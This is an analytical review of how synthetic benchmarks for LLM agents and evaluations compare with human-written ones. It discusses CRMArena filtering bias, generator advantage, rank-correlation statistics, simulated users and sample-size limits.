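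To find out which functions helped, Huang and colleagues removed some and let the models write their own queries instead. GPT-4o lost 26.7 points without the functions that do calculations on the output of other functions, and between 2.9 and 9.4 points without the other kinds. For GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Sonnet, removing functions raised the score in six of eight comparisons. Much of the test's difficulty for GPT-4o therefore came from chaining calculations, which a firm could do in ordinary code.

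An average score also doesn't show how reliable an agent is. An agent that scores 54% could always solve the same 54% of questions, or it could have a 54% chance of solving each one. In the second case, it would solve a given question ten times in a row only 0.2% of the time. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4o ten times on eight of the tasks and found that the share of questions it solved every time kept falling as they added runs, at nearly the same rate in all three setups.

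### Scores on CRMArena-Pro

In CRMArena-Pro, agents have only the general query tools. Huang and colleagues tested each model both with all the details in the first message and with the simulated user, who reveals them over a conversation. The scores are averages over four groups of skills.

| Model | Business customers, one message | Business customers, conversation | Consumers, one message | Consumers, conversation |
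|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.1% | 35.1% | 58.3% | 30.0% |
| o1 | 47.5% | 32.5% | 49.5% | 30.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.9% | 30.1% | 46.7% | 23.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.7% | 21.0% | 26.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 26.7% | 19.7% | 29.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.3% | 19.3% | 18.6% | 15.8% |

(The paper's text gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 57.6% for business customers, but that is its score for database questions alone.)

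GPT-4o scored 26.7% and 29.2%, well below the 38.2% it scored on CRMArena with the same ReAct method. The larger schema may explain part of the gap, but the tasks also changed, and the new databases contain far more text. Isolating the schema's effect would require asking the same questions about two copies of a company's data, one with extra record types.

The number of records doesn't explain the scores either. The consumer company has nearly twice as many records as the business-to-business one, yet six of the nine models did better on it when they had all the details at the start. In conversation, all nine did worse on it.

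Conversation lowered nearly every score. Huang and colleagues checked 20 conversations in which Gemini 2.5 Pro failed, and in nine of them the model had not obtained all the information it needed. Scores also depended on the type of work. In single-message tasks with business customers, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 83% of those that follow a set workflow, but only 34.7% of those that require searching and interpreting text.

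Adding a few lines of instructions can also change the results. Under the standard instructions, no model refused more than 3% of requests for confidential information. After Huang and colleagues told the models to decline such requests, GPT-4o's refusals in the single-message setting rose from 0% to 34.2%, while its score on two customer-facing tasks fell from 12.2% to 9.5%.

### Filters that remove what the generator can't solve

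CRMArena's content verifier, which discards any vague product name that GPT-4o can't match to the right purchase, limits difficulty in a less visible way.

Suppose GPT-4o resolves a given name with probability *q*, which varies from name to name. The filter keeps each name with probability *q*, so GPT-4o's average success rate on the names that remain is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid \text{kept}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[q^2]}{\mathbb{E}[q]}.$$

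If *q* is 0.9 for half the names and 0.1 for the other half, GPT-4o resolves 50% of them before filtering and 82% of those that remain afterwards. The discarded names include those that would have shown a newer model's advantage over GPT-4o.

The filter covers only this step, since an agent taking the test also has to find the list of purchases. GPT-4o scored 30.8% on these questions with ReAct and 46.2% with functions, so it probably fails mostly at finding the right records.

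A coding benchmark in *InfoSynth* (Garg, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect on whole problems. GPT-4o rewrote or combined existing Python problems, then wrote a solution and tests for each new one. A program ran the code and returned the results to GPT-4o, which revised its work until the tests passed or it ran out of attempts. Problems that never passed were left out. The original problems came from MBPP, a set of fairly simple exercises, and LeetCode, an interview practice site. For the "hard" set, GPT-4o was told only to make problems harder.

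| Problem set | Generated | Kept | Solved by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Solved by Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, original | – | – | 70.9% | 60.4% |
| MBPP, new | 1,002 | 539 | 64.8% | 45.8% |
| MBPP, hard | 1,007 | 219 | 56.6% | 30.1% |
| LeetCode, original | – | – | 31.1% | 11.8% |
| LeetCode, new | 997 | 163 | 42.3% | 22.7% |

(The paper labels the "Kept" figures as problems removed, but the pass rates fit only if they are the sizes of the final sets.)

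Asking for harder problems worked on MBPP, where Claude's pass rate fell by 14 points. On LeetCode, the new problems were easier than the originals for both models. The pipeline kept 54% of the new MBPP problems, 22% of the harder MBPP ones and 16% of the LeetCode ones, so it discarded the largest share where the problems were hardest. Some of these were duplicates, but others were too hard for GPT-4o. Garg and colleagues note that filtering also made the sets less novel, because GPT-4o struggles more with unfamiliar problems.

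The filter keeps most answers correct. The researchers checked 100 problems from each generated set by hand and found 96% to 98% correct. To get hard problems as well as correct answers, a benchmark builder could use a stronger model to solve the problems, or have experts review the ones the generator failed to solve.

### Novelty and diversity are not difficulty

Garg and colleagues also propose measuring a benchmark without running any models on it. An embedding model turns each problem into a point in space, with similar problems close together. If *p* is the distribution of the old problems and *q* that of the new ones, novelty is the KL divergence between them:

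$$\text{Novelty} = \int q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,dx.$$

It is high when the new problems lie where the old set has few. Diversity is the entropy of a single set, −∫ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*) d*x*, and is high when the set's problems are widely spread.

Nobody knows the true distributions, so the researchers estimate novelty from distances. For each of *m* new problems, they take the distance ν to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the *n* old ones, and the distance ρ to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the other new ones. In *d* dimensions the estimate is

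$$d\;\overline{\log(\nu/\rho)} + \log n - \log(m-1),$$

where the bar means the average over the new problems.

Suppose the sets of old and new problems are large and equal in size, and each problem is represented in ten dimensions. If every new problem is twice as far from the old problems as from the other new ones, novelty is about 10 × log 2, or 6.9.

These measures take little compute, and they rank known datasets sensibly. For example, HumanEval gets a low novelty score when compared with MBPP, a similar set of exercises. But novel problems aren't necessarily hard. In some versions of the sets, the pipeline kept the two of every three candidate problems that were least like the existing ones. This filtering generally raised novelty and diversity, but it made the "hard" MBPP set easier for all six models tested. Claude's pass rate rose from 56.6% to 66.0%.

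A diversity score for CRMArena would mainly reflect its 14 templates, because most of the questions would form a few tight clusters no matter how a model reworded them.

### Generated and human-written questions on the same passages

Checking whether generated tests are easier than human-written ones requires both kinds on the same material. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests, CondaQA and DROP. People wrote the original questions for both tests about Wikipedia passages. CondaQA questions are about what follows from a negated statement, and DROP questions require counting, comparing or calculating.

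One DROP passage describes an American football game. A person asked how many yards longer the last touchdown was than the first, which requires finding both lengths and subtracting. GPT-4 Turbo's question was how many touchdowns Kevin Smith scored, and the passage almost states the answer by describing one of them as his second of the game.

The researchers improved their prompts in rounds. In each round, one of them checked 16 questions against the original guidelines. The model wrote eight questions per passage, filtered them in response to further requests, and kept the first to pass.

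| Round | CondaQA: change | Valid | DROP: change | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions written for human annotators | 18.7% | Instructions written for human annotators | 62.5% |
| 2 | Same, but for the question alone | 25.0% | New prompt | 25.0% |
| 3 | New prompt | 37.5% | Filter out simple questions | 31.3% |
| 4 | Filter out questions that miss the negation, ask for stated facts or lack a valid answer type | 68.7% | Filter out several questions in one and wrong answer types | 43.8% |
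| 5 | Filter out questions that restate the negation | 81.2% | List nine kinds of reasoning in the prompt | 75.0% |
| 6 | Add examples of kinds of reasoning | 37.5% | Filter out questions that need outside knowledge | 100% |
| Larger sample | Round 5 prompt, 114 questions | 72.8% | Round 6 prompt, 115 questions | 88.7% |

Describing the kinds of reasoning improved the DROP prompt but made the CondaQA prompt much worse. Both selected prompts did worse on the larger sample, which is expected after choosing the best of several small results. A result of 16 valid questions out of 16 is consistent with a true validity rate as low as 79%.

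GPT-4 Turbo also edited the passages and questions. Each CondaQA bundle pairs one question with the original passage and three edited versions: one rewords the negation, one changes what it applies to, and one removes it. A model that understands the passage should get all four right. The share of valid edits ranged from 98.2% for removing a negation to 65.0% for adding a reasoning step to a DROP question.

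Sixteen language-processing researchers and doctoral students then compared generated and human-written items side by side, without knowing which were which, and judged which better met the guidelines. They slightly favoured the generated items. For CondaQA questions they chose the generated one 11 times and the human one 10 times, with 10 ties. For DROP questions the split was 8 to 6, with 18 ties. They preferred the generated versions by 10 to 6 when the edit reworded a negation, but the human versions by 11 to 6 when it added a reasoning step. Gill and colleagues attribute the good ratings to simplicity, because a plain question follows a guideline more closely than an inventive one. Experts judging whether items meet a specification may therefore prefer the easier ones.

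To test difficulty, the researchers used only generated items that one of them had judged valid. Three people recruited online answered each question, and the researchers kept it only if at least two gave the same answer. The table shows the share of CondaQA questions answered correctly and the DROP score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
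|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions, by an average of 7 points on CondaQA and 21 on DROP. But Gill and colleagues point out that Llama did worse on the generated CondaQA bundles, getting all four versions right in 36.4% of them, compared with 51.2% of the human-written ones. Qwen's bundle score also fell, by less than a point.

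The samples are small, with 59 generated CondaQA questions, 44 complete bundles and 66 DROP questions. GPT-4o's 14-point gain on CondaQA has a 95% margin of error of about 17 points, so chance alone could explain it. Its 23-point gain on DROP has a margin of about 16 points.

Another problem with the DROP comparison is that the human-written sample was harder for GPT-4o than the original test. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on the sample but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the original test. The generated questions, at 84.8, are therefore about as hard for GPT-4o as DROP as a whole. The human-written sample came from a set of questions that other researchers had chosen to edit, and they may have picked unusually hard ones. Gill and colleagues ruled out a high share of numerical answers as the cause of the low scores, because the generated set had an even higher share.

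The generated CondaQA questions averaged 18 words and the human-written ones 27, which is evidence, independent of these samples of scores, that the generated questions are simpler. Requiring two of three people to agree may also have removed some hard generated questions along with the ambiguous ones.

### Do the two versions rank models the same way?

An easy test can still put models in the right order, and Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree. For each pair of models, the two tests either agree on which is better (a concordant pair) or disagree (a discordant pair). With *C* concordant pairs, *D* discordant pairs and *n* models,

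$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

A tau of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, −1 means one reverses the other, and values near 0 mean they are unrelated. Five models make ten pairs. On DROP, all ten pairs rank in the same order on the human-written and generated questions, so tau is 1. On CondaQA, four pairs rank in the same order and six in the opposite order, so tau is (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2. GPT-4o ranks last on CondaQA's human-written questions and first on the generated ones.

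Gill and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests can't reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. Their CondaQA result is weak evidence for this. The five models score within about 11 points of each other on the human-written questions, and each score has a margin of error of about ±12 points, so the order within each test is mostly due to chance. If the models' orders on the two tests were unrelated, a tau of −0.2 or lower would occur 41% of the time.

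GPT-4o's jump may also come partly from how the researchers scored it, because they probably used fewer questions than for o3-mini, Llama and Qwen. Those three models' scores fit totals of 58 or 59 questions, but no whole number of correct answers out of 58 or 59 gives GPT-4o's scores of 69.8% and 84.1%. GPT-4o's scores do match 30 of 43 and 37 of 44, and 43 and 44 appear to be the numbers of complete bundles.

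The researchers repeated the CondaQA test with a separate chat for each passage instead of one for the whole bundle, and the results support this reading. In this run, GPT-4o came second on the human-written questions and tied for second on the generated ones, and its scores on both sets are consistent with a total of 59 questions. Tau for single questions stayed about the same, at −0.25 after correcting for ties, but tau for complete bundles went from −0.32 to +0.53. Since changing the chat format can reverse the sign, the samples are too small to show whether the rankings agree.

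The agreement on DROP is more informative because only one of the 120 possible orders of five models gives a tau of +1. But the gaps between models are larger on DROP, which makes the order easier to reproduce.

Gill and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two reading tests and one generator, and that better prompts might exist. They also suspect that breaking the writing into small, checked steps made the questions more valid but also easier to answer. Prompting for harder questions would mean repeating the whole cycle of checking questions, collecting human answers and running models. The human answers alone cost $1,744. They recommend generated questions for large sets of simple checks and human-written ones for complex cases.

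### Whether stronger generators write harder tests

GPT-4 Turbo was already an old model when Gill and colleagues published, so newer generators might do better. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) had five models write test tasks for customer-service agents at an airline and a shop. The generators were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three Llama models with 70, 8 and 1 billion parameters. Each task describes a customer's request and how the agent should respond under company policy. GPT-4o did the final steps for all five because the weaker models couldn't complete them reliably.

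Three language models then judged the 975 tasks. To measure complexity, they counted how many policy rules each request broke. For example, a customer might ask to remove a passenger when the policy only allows changes to passenger details. All three judges found that stronger generators wrote requests that broke more rules, for both companies. The strongest produced about 1.5 to 2.3 violations per task, compared with 0.38 to 0.60 for airline tasks from τ³-bench, a human-written successor to Tau-Bench. The stronger generators' tasks were also generally more consistent with the policy and with the customer's request.

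Koren and colleagues never ran an agent on these tasks, so they have no failure rates. The number of rules a request breaks is a feature of the task, like the number of record types in a database, and breaking more rules may not make the task harder. A request that breaks three rules gives the agent three reasons to refuse, and spotting any one of them may be enough. Agents may also fail an inconsistent task from a weak generator only because the expected answer is wrong.

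The validation is also partly circular. The researchers assumed that stronger models write better tests and checked their measures by whether these ranked the generators in that order, so the ranking can't also prove the assumption. As an independent check, one person rated 50 tasks, and their counts of broken rules agreed moderately well with the judges' (tau of 0.55 to 0.67). To settle whether stronger models write better tests, a set of agents would have to attempt all five generators' tasks, and people would have to check the failures for bad answer keys.

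### What newer models score

The published CRMArena scores are old. In July 2026, Salesforce's leaderboard had o1 in first place with 64.3% and listed no model newer than o1 and DeepSeek-R1. For CRMArena-Pro, *CRMWeaver* added two open-weight models from 2025, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2, but reused the original scores for the OpenAI and Gemini models. None of these sources has a score for a model released in 2026.

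Several recent models score above 80% on two similar tests. On CRMAgentBench, which has 97 tasks in customer service, sales, marketing and other business roles, *Salesforce Koa* (2026), a paper about a Salesforce language model, reports 91% for both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. An agent completes a task only if it passes every check. On the similarly named CRM-Agent-Bench, Banerjee and colleagues report 83.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 82.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 64.3% for GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model from 2025.

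These scores can't be converted into CRMArena scores because the tasks and tools differ. They make it likely, though, that current models would far exceed o1's 64.3% on CRMArena, which reflects how hard the tasks were for agents around the start of 2025. CRM-Agent-Bench is also becoming less able to separate the best models, since its top five scores are within 2.4 points of each other and each has a margin of error of about three points.

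### Training on similar tasks

A test also becomes easier for a model that has practised on similar questions. In *LAM SIMULATOR*, Hoang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated practice questions for CRMArena with templates and computed answers, much as the benchmark's builders did for the test. They chose six of the nine tasks, used four for practice and held back two, the questions about transfers and about the most common issue.

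The models repeatedly attempted 400 practice questions, and the researchers kept 500 successful attempts per model, including some in which the model made a mistake and corrected it at the next step. The researchers then trained each model on its own successful attempts and tested it on the benchmark's questions, which were new to it.

| Model | Four practised tasks, before | After | Two held-back tasks, before | After |
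|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7% | 83.5% | 89.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.3% | 55.6% | 35.4% | 92.3% |

Across all six tasks, GPT-4o's average score rose from 62.3% to 86.4%. The paper reports that GPT-4o mini's average rose from 18.5% to 67.8%, but the starting score should be 17.3%, because the paper lists 8.0% for one task where CRMArena's own results show 0.8%.

GPT-4o's gain came almost entirely from the practised tasks. Its score on questions about which month had the most cases for a product rose from 27.7% to 98.5%. GPT-4o mini also improved greatly on the held-back tasks, probably because it learned to use the functions, which it had handled badly before.

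The gains depended on correct answers. Hoang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on tasks that language models had written and graded, and its score fell below its starting point, to 54.6%. When they used their own tasks with a language model as the grader, it scored 76.8%.

Five hundred worked examples were therefore enough to remove most of the difficulty of these six tasks for GPT-4o. The trained models may have become better at customer-service data in general, or they may have learned how this benchmark phrases its questions and which functions answer them. Testing them on a second generated company, with different templates and functions, would help distinguish between these explanations.

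## Checking whether scores carry over to human-written and real tasks

After practising on CRMArena-style questions, GPT-4o scored 86% on six of the benchmark's tasks, but that doesn't establish that it became better at real support work. Showing that would require a comparison with human-written or real tasks, which CRMArena doesn't have, so the evidence comes from other kinds of test. That evidence is mixed.

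### Two studies in which the order held

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that turns any set of documents into a test. Several language models read a passage and a summary of the whole document, then write questions, answers and supporting quotations. A program discards questions whose quotations don't closely match the passage and merges near-duplicate questions.

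To check the tool, the team used it to imitate MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. They gave the tool a few Wikipedia pages on each of seven subjects, for under $2 per subject, and tested eight models on both the original and the imitation. The averages below are calculated from the published subject scores.

| Model | MMLU | Generated version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.8% | 73.3% |
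| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen1 72B | 80.3% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 66.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen1 7B | 62.0% | 59.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 42.8% |

The two orders are identical, so Spearman's rho is 1.00, as Shashidhar and colleagues report. (Some of the averages printed in the paper don't match its subject scores, and taken as printed they would give 0.93.)

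The match is less surprising because the models differ so much in ability. Llama 2 7B would come last on almost any exam. The models in second to fourth place are within 0.6 points of each other on the generated version, and each average has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so their order there is largely luck. Even if those three had finished in reverse order, rho would still be 0.90.

Shashidhar and colleagues also conclude that the generated questions are harder. Scores are 8 points lower on average, but nearly all of the drop comes from social science, where they fell by 36 points, and world religions, where they fell by 28. Scores rose in virology, nutrition and anatomy. In social science, seven of the eight models scored between 46% and 52% on the generated questions, although their scores on the original questions ranged from 80% to 92%. Ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys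 may explain why models of such different strength scored so similarly. In a separate check of 2,000 questions that the tool had generated from newer documents, human reviewers judged about 15% invalid.

A firm could have used the generated exam to choose the best model, but not to decide which subjects to trust a model with. On MMLU, the eight models scored higher in social science than in anatomy (83% against 66%), but on the generated version they scored much lower in social science (48% against 73%). This reversal also explains why the paper's rho is only 0.30 across all 56 pairs of model and subject. Within social science alone, the two versions still rank the models similarly, with a rho of 0.88.

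In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) used six existing sets of human-written questions, on subjects from general trivia to computer security. They took 100 passages from each set, had language models write new questions about them, and tested a range of models on both versions. The published coefficients are consistent with a ranking of 15 models for the multiple-choice questions and 14 for the open-ended ones. The table shows how well results on the two versions matched for some of the question generators. The last column is Pearson's correlation, which measures whether the scores themselves rise and fall together.

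| Generator | Rank agreement, multiple choice | Rank agreement, open-ended | Score correlation, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Five models together | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Phi-4 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The choice of generator strongly affects how well a benchmark distinguishes models. GPT-4.1 mini wrote multiple-choice questions so easy that every model scored near 100%, which means the differences between their scores are mostly chance. Majurski and Matuszek attribute this to question length, because some generators include so much detail that they give away part of the answer.

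However, Llama 4 Maverick rewrote most of the human-written questions for the main results, because they made no sense without their passage or had no wrong options to choose from. For example, it rewrote "What day was the game played on?" to name the game, the stadium and the city. Rewriting removed some of the vagueness that separates real questions from generated ones. It may also explain why the questions Llama 4 Maverick generated itself matched the human-written set best.

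### A study in which the order depended on what changed

A retrieval system searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) tested such systems on four datasets. Two were public sets of questions about Wikipedia, and two contained questions that people had typed into internal assistants at Pegasystems, a business-software company. For each dataset, GPT-4o wrote 100 synthetic questions with answers, and the researchers compared the systems' results on these with their results on 94 to 100 human questions.

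In the first experiment, GPT-4o mini wrote all the answers and only the search settings changed. The system retrieved one passage, up to five, up to ten, or always ten regardless of how well they matched. These four settings ranked in mostly the same order on synthetic and human questions. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, averaged 0.84 when the researchers scored answers by BLEU, which counts phrases shared with the reference answer, and 0.67 when they scored similarity of meaning.

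The second experiment kept the search settings fixed and varied the answering model among GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model. The rankings often disagreed, with a tau near zero or negative for several combinations of collection and measure. No measure showed consistent agreement across the collections.

Context precision, which measures whether the search puts the useful passages at the top of its list, failed even in the first experiment, with an average tau of only 0.08. It was high on the synthetic questions whatever the settings, because GPT-4o had written each question from a single document and the search usually found that document first. With most of the human questions, the system that retrieved one passage did clearly worse. People who type a question into a company assistant haven't just read the page that answers it, so they use different words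 from the page and may need facts from several pages.

### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is how far apart the systems are. Suppose two systems' true scores differ by Δ on both tests, and each test measures that gap with a standard error of *s*. Each test then puts the pair in the right order with probability Φ(Δ/*s*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The tests agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the pair's expected contribution to tau is

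$$\mathbb{E}[\tau_{\text{pair}}] = \big(2\,\Phi(\Delta/s) - 1\big)^2.$$

With 100 questions and scores around 50%, the standard error of the difference between the two systems' scores, *s*, is about 7 points if their mistakes are unrelated and smaller if they tend to fail the same questions.

| True gap between two systems | Expected tau between two equally good tests |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.05 |
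| 5 points | 0.27 |
| 10 points | 0.71 |
| 20 points | 0.99 |

Two tests that measure the same thing can seem unrelated if the systems are close and the tests are short. YourBench compared models up to 35 points apart, with hundreds of questions in most subjects. The retrieval study compared answering models that all read the same passages, with about 100 questions per collection, so its low tau is partly due to chance. The four settings in its first experiment were easy to rank, since a system that sees more passages usually answers better, and almost any sensible test would find that order.

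Chance may not fully explain why the rankings disagreed, and van Elburg and colleagues point to two other causes. The synthetic questions were more specific than most of the human ones, which leaves less room for answering models to differ. GPT-4o also wrote both the questions and the reference answers, which may have favoured models with a similar style. But the rankings disagreed even under measures that ignore the reference answer, so its style can't be the only cause.

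The human benchmarks are also imperfect. For the two company collections, experts kept only the questions they considered relevant and sensible, then corrected answers that the company's assistants had already given. The "human" answers therefore started as model output, and the comparison left out the messiest real questions.

### Order without scores: the SHELF test

Bommarito (2026) tested the claim on more systems in *SHELF*, a benchmark for library work. It contains 62,899 short documents that 25 language models wrote for specified subjects, genres and audiences. Bommarito ranked 24 embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, by how well a simple classifier could use those numbers to name a document's subject. He repeated the ranking on 3,016 passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and on 4,924 real catalogue records.

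The SHELF ranking had a rho of 0.87 with the Gutenberg ranking (95% interval 0.61 to 0.98) and 0.77 with the catalogue ranking (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96). The rankings from the two human-written collections had a rho of 0.96 with each other. A synthetic test's agreement with human-written tests should be judged against how well the human-written tests agree with each other, which few studies report.

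Bommarito had already seen the classification results when he set a rule for what would count as agreement on three further types of task, which he had not yet run. The rule required a rho of at least 0.6 with an interval entirely above zero. All three types passed on both collections, but they reuse the same documents and labels, so they aren't independent confirmations. When he dropped the three weakest models, every comparison still passed, but the lowest rho fell to 0.66, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.93. That fits the arithmetic above, since weak models are the easiest to rank.

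The scores themselves did not carry over. A word-counting classifier trained and tested on SHELF reached a macro-F1 of 0.88, which averages performance over the 21 subjects on a scale from 0 to 1. The same method reached 0.51 when trained and tested on Gutenberg, and 0.56 when trained and tested on the catalogue records. It reached only 0.32 when Bommarito trained it on SHELF and tested it on Gutenberg.

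One cause is that the generated documents name their own subject too often. The subject's name appears in the first 200 words of 19% of SHELF documents, against 6% of Gutenberg passages. Deleting such giveaway words lowered the average score by 3.4 points on SHELF and 1.2 on Gutenberg. But the order of the models barely changed, because the words had helped every model by about the same amount, and agreement with Gutenberg fell only from 0.87 to 0.83.

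A flaw that affects all systems equally distorts their scores but not their ranking. If a flaw helps one system more than the others, it distorts the ranking too, and the system most likely to benefit is the one that wrote the test.

### GPT-4o as author, examiner and candidate

In CRMArena-Pro, GPT-4o wrote the company's records, and Huang and colleagues then tested it as an agent on them. GPT-4o also extracted the final answer from each agent's last message and judged whether agents had properly refused requests for confidential information.

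Each of GPT-4o's roles could bias the results. As the author, it may have written emails and call transcripts that it finds easier to interpret than other models do. GPT-4o's content verifier in the original CRMArena would have the same effect, because it kept only the vague product names that GPT-4o could resolve. As the extractor, GPT-4o may be better at finding the answer in messages phrased like its own. As the judge, it may more readily recognise refusals written in the style of its own model family.

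An inflated score for a model on items that it, or a close relative, wrote is called *generator advantage*. Measuring it takes two tests and several models. If *g* is the generator and *o* is the average of the other models, then

$$GA = (S_g - S_o) - (H_g - H_o),$$

where *S* is a score on the synthetic test and *H* a score on a human-written one. Subtracting the human-written gap matters because a generator may lead simply by being the better model.

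GPT-4o doesn't lead on the data it generated. Among the nine models that Huang and colleagues tested, it came seventh for the business-to-business company and sixth for the consumer one, whether the details came in one message or over a conversation. This rules out an advantage large enough to put it first, but not a smaller one. On single-message tasks for the business-to-business company, GPT-4o scored 26.7% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 25.2%. If GPT-4o would have scored 22% on equally hard records that people wrote, and Llama the same 25.2%, the synthetic data would have reversed their order. Checking this would require a human-written control, which CRMArena-Pro lacks.

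The effect looks small in the studies that have a control. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions for the reading tests by Gill and colleagues described earlier. By the formula above, its advantage was −4.8 points on CondaQA and +2.1 on DROP, both well within chance for samples of that size. In SHELF, Bommarito had four language models sort documents by subject and compared each model's accuracy on documents from its own family with its accuracy on the rest. The differences ranged from −5.3 to +2.7 points, with no consistent direction. But a model family's writing style is unlikely to matter much when the task is to name a document's subject.

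CRMArena-Pro is probably somewhere in between. Most of its answers are record IDs, which have no writing style. Style could matter more for the help-article questions, where agents earn credit for using the same words as a model-written answer, and for the refusal scores, which GPT-4o assigns. When agents had added instructions to decline confidential requests, GPT-4o counted refusals from GPT-4o mini on 62.9% of single-message requests, the highest share of any model. The share was 37.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 34.2% for GPT-4o itself, and 24.2% for OpenAI's o1 and two Gemini models. The scores show no clear pattern by model family, but they don't establish whether GPT-4o mini refused more often or GPT-4o judged its replies more leniently. Having people label a hundred of the replies would help distinguish the two.

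### Simulated users

Huang and colleagues found one error in 20 conversations with CRMArena-Pro's simulated user, a rate of 5% with a 95% interval that reaches 25%. The paper describes the sample once as 20 randomly chosen conversations and once as 20 in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed. If they were all failures, the 5% applies only to failed conversations.

That would make it possible to estimate how much the simulator lowers an agent's score. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 64.9% of the conversation tasks for the business-to-business company. If the simulator caused 5% of those failures, a faultless one would raise the agent's score from about 35% to 38%. At the upper end of the interval, the gain would be 16 points.

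An error count also misses cases where the simulated user follows its instructions but behaves unlike a real customer or manager. In the single-message tests, the agent receives any rules it needs, such as how to calculate handle time or which support agent should get a new case, but in the conversation tests the agent has to ask the simulated user for them. A real manager might not know the exact rule and would expect the agent to look it up. Some of the drop from 54% to 35% may therefore reflect the need to ask users for rules, which a workplace may not require.

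The simulated user is also told to end the conversation if the agent finds no matching records. A real manager who remembered three transfers last month would object, which would give the agent another chance.

### Model graders on real students' work

A model that marks generated answers well may do worse on answers that people wrote. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 224 real high-school exam answers to 14 mathematics problems and had language models of varying ability write another 224 while posing as students. Human experts scored both sets, and then four leading models graded them with the same marking scheme.

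| Grader | Exact match with experts, synthetic | Exact match, real | Off by two points or more, synthetic | Off by two points or more, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% | 43.4% | 48.7% |

All four models did worse on the real answers, although DeepSeek's increase in large errors is small enough to be chance. The real answers were clear enough to grade fairly consistently. A second person who graded 50 of them gave the same score as the first in 82% of cases and never differed by two points or more. The experts marked 328 faulty passages in the synthetic answers and 278 in the real ones, so a lack of errors doesn't explain why the synthetic answers were easier.

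Mao and colleagues found that the models' mistakes fell into a few recurring patterns, while the students' were more varied. The students' steps were also harder for a language model to predict. When Gemini's scores differed most from the experts', it had most often misjudged how serious an error was, typically by giving partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there.

In one CRMArena task, an agent has to decide whether a support worker broke company policy in a chat, but GPT-4o wrote the chats. If real staff break rules in more varied ways than the staff in these chats do, an agent could do well on the benchmark and still miss many real violations.

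### Running a small set of real tasks

A firm can check whether benchmark scores carry over by running the same agent on some of its own tasks. It could draw 100 requests at random from its log, have two staff members agree on the correct answer to each, and run the agent on a private copy of the database. Only the scores need to leave the firm. The sample should keep vague and badly typed requests, because the main fault of the synthetic sample is that its requests are too tidy.

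With 100 tasks and a score near 50%, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} \approx 0.098,$$

or about 10 points either way. That is enough to expose a synthetic test that is badly out of line. If an agent scores 35% on the synthetic tasks and completes 52 of the 100 real ones, the interval runs from 42% to 62%, so the synthetic test is too hard for this firm's work. If the agent completes 40, the interval runs from 30% to 50%, and the two scores could be equal or 15 points apart. A set of 100 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only when it is about 14 points or more.

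Sample size also limits comparisons between agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-4o by 15 points in the business-to-business conversations. If the real gap is that large, a test with 100 tasks per agent would detect it about 70% of the time, and more often if both agents attempt the same tasks. Gemini's lead over o1 was 2.6 points, and confirming a gap that small would take about 5,000 tasks per agent.

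Small test sets are least reliable for measuring rare failures. If an agent leaks no confidential information in 100 requests, its true leak rate could still be as high as 3%. For a firm that handles 10,000 such requests a month, that could mean 300 leaks.

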